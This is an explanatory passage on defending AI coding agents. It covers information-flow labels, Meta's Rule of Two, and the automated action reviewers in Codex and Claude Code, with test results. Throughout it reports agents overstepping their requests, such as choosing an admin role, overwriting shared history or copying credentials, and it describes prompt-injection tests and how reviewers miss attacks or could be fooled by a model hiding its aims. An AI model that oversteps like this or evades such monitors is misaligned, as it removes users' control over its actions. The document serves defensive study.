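*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of information flow in agents, points out that the agent can't remove this label. The paper also gives an example of a task that requires mixing trusted and untrusted data: finding a friend's payment details on their website and sending them $50. A strict integrity rule would block the payment, even though the user asked for it.

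Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, try to make these rules practical. Their labels replace "secret" and "public" with a set of permitted readers, R, and add a level of trust, t. Combining two pieces of data gives

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

When an agent combines two pieces of information, only people or systems allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. If the owner and the developer may read the website's log, and the owner and the accountant may read the sales figures, a message based on both may go only to the owner.

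The harness works out the label a tool call would produce and checks it before running the call. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in a single step, because checking only what the agent had already read would let the email through. After the tool runs, the harness also checks its actual output before the model sees it.

If the agent needs to read an untrusted page, the harness can start a temporary copy of the agent to do so. The copy returns its answer in a fixed form, such as a yes or no, a number within set limits or a choice from a list, and the harness discards anything else. Text planted in the page could still make the copy choose the wrong answer, but it couldn't pass new instructions to the main agent.

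A person, a fixed rule or another model can approve a send that breaks a rule, but only for that exact call and only once. Approval doesn't relax the label, so the next send needs its own decision.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested the system with three models on 24 tasks from an existing security benchmark and 20 office tasks they designed. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with the protection. On the office tasks, attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of comparable runs without it. The protection slightly reduced the share of office tasks the agents completed, from 90%–92.5% to 88%–90%. On the security benchmark, the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks with the protection.

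Most of the usefulness came from letting agents recover after a block. When the researchers removed the suggested remedies from one agent, its success rate on the office tasks fell from 88% to 35%. Without the temporary copies, the rate fell to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case.

The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so the absence of attacks is weaker evidence than it would be if the runs were independent. Independent runs would suggest a true rate below about 0.2%. The protection also depends on accurate labels. If someone marks the shop's settings file as public, the harness will let the agent send its contents anywhere the other rules allow.

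### The Rule of Two

A simpler approach is to limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent may have any two of these in one session without supervision. An agent that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. The list resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it also covers changes the agent makes, so it applies to planted instructions that destroy data as well as those that leak it.

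In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent can access and change production systems. Meta would filter the agent's input by author so that it could work without constant supervision. An agent that researches the web would run without access to private data. Meta says an agent's restrictions can also change partway through a session. For example, the agent could browse first, then turn off communication before it opens internal systems. Under Meta's definition, the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those systems, because the untrusted text is still in its context.

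The rule is easy to apply when designing an agent, but many useful agents need all three abilities. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, observes that agents that companies already use often have all three. Evoke Security (2025), another security company, objects that human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails".

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an agent that lacks one of the three abilities in Meta's Rule of Two is probably much safer than one that has all three and a tired reviewer. Meta acknowledges that users may approve actions without checking them and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Agents in *SNARE* copied credentials into a migration script with no attacker involved, and an agent that followed the rule could do the same.

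### Protecting the web shop's password

The shop's agent has all three abilities: it reads a log that contains visitors' text, works on a server with customer data, and changes the database. The owner could use several controls to protect the password:

| Control | Effect on the password | Work for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| An account that can't open the settings file | The agent never reads it | Set up the account and a substitute settings file for tests |
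| A list of permitted domains | Commands can't send it to an unlisted domain | Maintain the list and decide about new domains |
| Information-flow labels | The harness blocks sends to anyone who may not have it | Label the data and every tool |

Only the separate account would have kept the password safe from the start. With the other two, the agent could still read the password, and the harness would normally send it to the model provider with the next query. Labels could prevent that only if they also covered the connection to the provider.

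Because the agent has a separate account, it can't test the website with its live settings, so the owner would have to provide a test database with masked customer data and a separate password. The upgrade doesn't need the website's password, because PostgreSQL's upgrade program normally runs under the database's own system account. But that account can read the customer table, so the agent shouldn't have general use of it. The harness should use it only to run the exact migration command the owner has approved.

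The owner's approval is also useful for exceptions that a fixed rule would handle badly. Suppose the migration fails and the hosting company's support team asks for the error log, which might contain customers' email addresses. A rule that allows logs to be sent would disclose the addresses, but the team couldn't help if the rule blocked all logs. The owner could read the relevant lines, have the agent remove the addresses, and approve sending that version once. The request would have to show the text itself, since a file name wouldn't reveal the addresses. If the log has thousands of lines, the agent should send only the few that describe the failure, so that the owner can read everything before it is sent.

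## Automated reviewers in place of people

The owner of the web shop can read a few lines of an error log before the agent sends them, but can't read every command in a long session that closely. An automated reviewer can check far more actions, usually within seconds. Like a person, it can make two kinds of error, measured by its miss rate (the share of dangerous actions it lets through) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks). Codex's reviewer is named Auto-review, and Claude Code has one in its auto mode.

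### What the reviewer receives and returns

When a Codex agent asks to act outside its sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI, this reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output. It doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to find missing information, but rarely does. It returns a decision and a reason.

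*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, gives two reasons for using a separate reviewer instead of letting the main agent judge its own requests. Training pushes the main agent to complete the task, so it may treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. A reviewer that only decides whether an action should run is also easier to test and monitor.

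Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and most tool calls, but no tool output. Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that the user has already agreed.

The reviewer caught less overreach when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool output to its input. With only the tool calls, the reviewer had the lowest miss rate of all the combinations tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

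Codex's reviewer sees tool output, so it can trace where a value came from, but it may also read text that an outsider wrote.

After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

### Results for Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three it stopped and asked the user, so a person had to deal with 3 requests instead of 720.

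Such a low refusal rate doesn't show that the reviewer is accurate, just as a person's approval rate doesn't show how carefully they read. OpenAI measured accuracy using cases that it knew the reviewer should refuse, many of them synthetic.

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overreach | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injection, three classes | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injection, all classes | 90.2% |
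| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The three classes are running an outsider's code, leaking secrets and uploading data to an external destination. The lower figure, for all classes, also covers destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the extra missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and its researchers often agreed. If so, the 90.2% partly measures disagreement about what counts as dangerous. The MonitoringBench test counts a run as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is easier than refusing every harmful one. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases each test contained, so readers can't work out how precise the rates are.

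Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and in OpenAI's own testing it wrongly approved some commands. They also say it doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its aims, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or act entirely inside the sandbox.

Auto-review does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox, as 93% did in the snapshot, so even an honest mistake there goes unreviewed. If the web shop's only backup were in a folder the agent may write to, the agent could delete it without review. OpenAI therefore describes the reviewer as a complement to a well-designed sandbox.

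### Auto mode's three tiers

In the design that Anthropic published in spring 2026, Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers:

1. File reads, searches and other built-in tools that can't change anything run without review, as does anything that the user's allow rules cover.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review.
3. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, file changes elsewhere and new helper agents go to the reviewer.

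A broad allow rule could let almost every dangerous command skip the third tier. While auto mode is on, Claude Code therefore suspends rules that it recognises as permitting arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows any Python program. It restores them when the user leaves the mode.

The reviewer works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the reviewer examines the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage rarely runs.

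Anthropic tells the reviewer to judge an action's real effect instead of its wording, and to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

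The default rules in Anthropic's current documentation block production deployments and migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Other rules distinguish secrets from merely sensitive data and limit where each may go. The agent may not post content from a private repository on a public site. Even in a private repository, it may put a customer's email address from a live system into a bug report only if the user has named both that detail and the recipient.

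In August, Anthropic described "hard denies", actions the reviewer should never approve, even if the user agrees to them. They cover cases where a wrong decision would be hardest to repair, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own entries. Anyone who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The reviewer also examines a helper agent's task before the helper starts. Inside the helper's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never authorised would look authorised. A separate program scans tool output for planted instructions and adds a warning before the main agent reads the output. The program doesn't remove the planted text, so the main agent still has to heed the warning, and the reviewer serves as a backstop if it doesn't.

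### The first results and the question of consent

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless real actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage reduced false alarms from about 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but it also let through roughly ten percentage points more of the overreach.

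The reviewer missed nine of the 52 cases, or 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may do better or worse on those cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a set of code changes proposed for review, and the agent then overwrites the shared history of the code. Overwriting history is one way to do the clean-up, but the user didn't mention it. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new one.

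Consent is hard to judge because people rarely spell out what they permit. A reviewer that requires an action to match the user's request exactly blocks much of what the user wanted, while one that accepts any related request as consent misses actions the user didn't permit. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

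The current documentation sets stricter conditions for approving a blocked action in conversation. Users have to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch's history the agent may overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. A prohibition is easier to express. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block every upload of commits until the user lifts the ban. But the ban exists only in the conversation, so summarizing older messages can remove it.

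### When a person gets the decision back

If errors are independent, a reviewer with a 0.4% false alarm rate has about a 55% chance of wrongly refusing at least one of 200 harmless actions in a session. Ending the session after every refusal would make long tasks impractical, so the agent first tries another way.

If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Users can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one to be retried. Anthropic says repeated refusals usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. In the original design, a non-interactive run ended when it reached either limit, since nobody was there to ask. Such a run now continues without the refused action.

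Codex interrupts the agent's current turn (its work on one message from the user) after Auto-review refuses three actions in a row or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. The user can approve a refused action for a single retry. Auto-review also checks the retry, and can still refuse it if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

When the automated reviewer gives no answer, Claude Code blocks the action. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. In auto mode, Claude Code bypasses the reviewer for certain recognised deletions, such as removing the user's whole home folder, and asks the person at the terminal. If nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the deletion.

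Apart from these special cases, a person usually gets involved only after refusals. If the reviewer approves a dangerous action on the first attempt, the action runs without anyone seeing a request.

### Evidence from August 2026

When Anthropic announced the new default in August, it compared automatic and manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database.

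Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones. Anthropic found a higher rate in the manual sessions at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety system flagged automatic sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes. Anthropic doesn't say how often the system flagged each kind or how many sessions it compared. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on production systems, where a mistake is more likely to be serious.

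The grading adds uncertainty because a model judged both how bad the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Anthropic's own reviewer made most of its mistakes on that second question. Anthropic reports no comparison between the model's grades and human ones. The direction of the result is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check its size.

Apollo Research tested the reviewer in a two-week pilot, inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic but held back a second set for a retest. On that set, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

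Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure may slightly overstate the reviewer's performance, because Anthropic had seen some of the attacks. If the miss rate on the withheld set also started at 12%, the reported changes would leave it at about 8%, which is still an improvement on attacks Anthropic couldn't prepare for. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weak points.

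Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside company, to test prompt injection. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. All the agents used the same browser tools, which Trajectory Labs supplied.

| Agent | Without a reviewer | With an automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% of attacks succeeded, on average | 0% |
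| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about Claude Code's reviewer. An average of 0.09% matches about two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models, so the models had resisted nearly every attack before the reviewer could contribute. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewer helps, since the success rate fell by more than two-thirds with the same model. Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying models, not of all the safeguards in each product, and notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review.

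None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%, but ten runs of the same scenario aren't independent tests. Treating the 72 scenarios as the sample raises that limit to about 4%. Willison (2026), who coined the term "lethal trifecta", wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

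### Tests without Anthropic's sponsorship

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on two sets of tasks. The first contains 682 ordinary development requests that lead to harm if the agent carries them out carelessly. Harm occurred in 14.8% of these tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. In the second set, a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also destroys a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these 102 tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval.

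These gains are small, but the test used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so it doesn't reproduce the product that Anthropic ships. The runs without approval also appear to have used a different harness, which could account for part of the difference.

A cleaner comparison kept Claude Code and both models the same and changed only the information given to the reviewer. In Caper, the researchers' own system, the harness saves the state of the agent's container, then runs the command there with the network off. It gives the reviewer a short report of the command's effects, such as which files it changed and whether it read a password file. The harness keeps the result if the reviewer approves and restores the saved state otherwise. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the development requests and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage when Caper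 replaced auto mode's own reviewer.

The report also reduced false alarms. Each hidden-damage task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Outside Claude Code, the Caper reviewer blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had no report and 1.0% when it had one.

One task resembles the web shop's upgrade. The user asked for a database migration, but the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer rejected the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration part.

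Caper can undo only what happens inside the container, so it suits the shop's rehearsal better than the live migration. On the live server, customers might place orders during the trial run, and restoring the earlier state would erase those orders.

In *AJAR*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reviewer permits beyond what a task needs. For 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, they offered each reviewer actions that the task didn't require, such as changing the wrong standing order. They gave more weight to actions that were irreversible or affected other people. Auto mode, this time with Claude Sonnet 5, allowed 30% of the unneeded actions by weight. Four research systems allowed 8% to 13% in their standard configurations. A simple list that permits any use of the tools a task requires would have allowed 36%.

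The stricter systems usually interfered more with the work. Auto mode refused at most 8 of 316 permitted actions, while the others refused between 17 and 127. Turning on auto mode reduced the share of tasks completed from 92.4% to 89.0%. Some of its leniency is deliberate, because Anthropic built it to stop dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. But these tasks involved no coding, so the result may not apply to work on a server.

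*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. OwnYourAI's article of the same name reports that the whole system missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions in a test with 253 state-changing actions, largely because the agent made changes through file edits, which skipped review. The tasks were much harder than ordinary traffic, but the result shows how much protection depends on s, the share of harmful actions that the harness stops for review.

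### The change of default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 7 August it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through cloud providers still had to turn it on.

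Anthropic later extended the default to every plan and provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to its current documentation. On 22 October, Anthropic said most other Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, start in Manual mode instead. So do non-interactive runs in recent versions if nobody has set a mode. Administrators can also turn auto mode off.

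These details change quickly. Soldani (2026) counted 41 pages added to Claude Code's documentation and 29 removed between the August edition of *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* and 12 November 2026. An organisation that settled its approval rules in summer therefore needs to check which mode its sessions now start in.

### Inattentive and careful users

The argument for the new default is that people review routine prompts poorly. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer did. Automated review is also fast enough to use on every shell command. In the earlier example of a rare 200-hour loss, each check would save about one minute on average with a catch rate of 83%. The reviewer tested by Wu, Chen and colleagues typically took 3.2 seconds. At that speed, a check would be worth the wait even if the dangerous action were nearly twenty times rarer.

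Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who reads every request carefully. That user would have to catch more than about 83% of overreach to do better than the reviewer did on the 52 real cases. Nobody in the studies of human approval came close to that rate, but those studies didn't observe experts looking after their own systems. The claim that careful people do better is therefore plausible but largely untested.

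The best argument for human approval is that the automated reviewer most often fails when it has to decide what the user agreed to, which the user knows better than any model. The automated reviewer has the advantage when a long command's effect is hard to read, or when the prompt is the two-hundredth of the day.

When the default changed, careful users who had relied on Manual mode without selecting it in the settings moved to auto mode, along with those who approved everything by reflex. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so careful users lose both the approval prompts and some chances to correct a misunderstanding.

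In auto mode, a rule that requires asking still prompts the user, so a person can make the few decisions that matter most and leave the rest to the model.

The web shop's migration is the kind of high-stakes production change that Anthropic advises people to review themselves. Auto mode's default rules block production migrations unless the user has authorised them, and the automated reviewer would have to decide whether "upgrade the database" was specific enough. The owner can instead add a rule that makes Claude Code always show them the command and ask for approval before it runs PostgreSQL's upgrade program. The automated reviewer would still handle routine commands.
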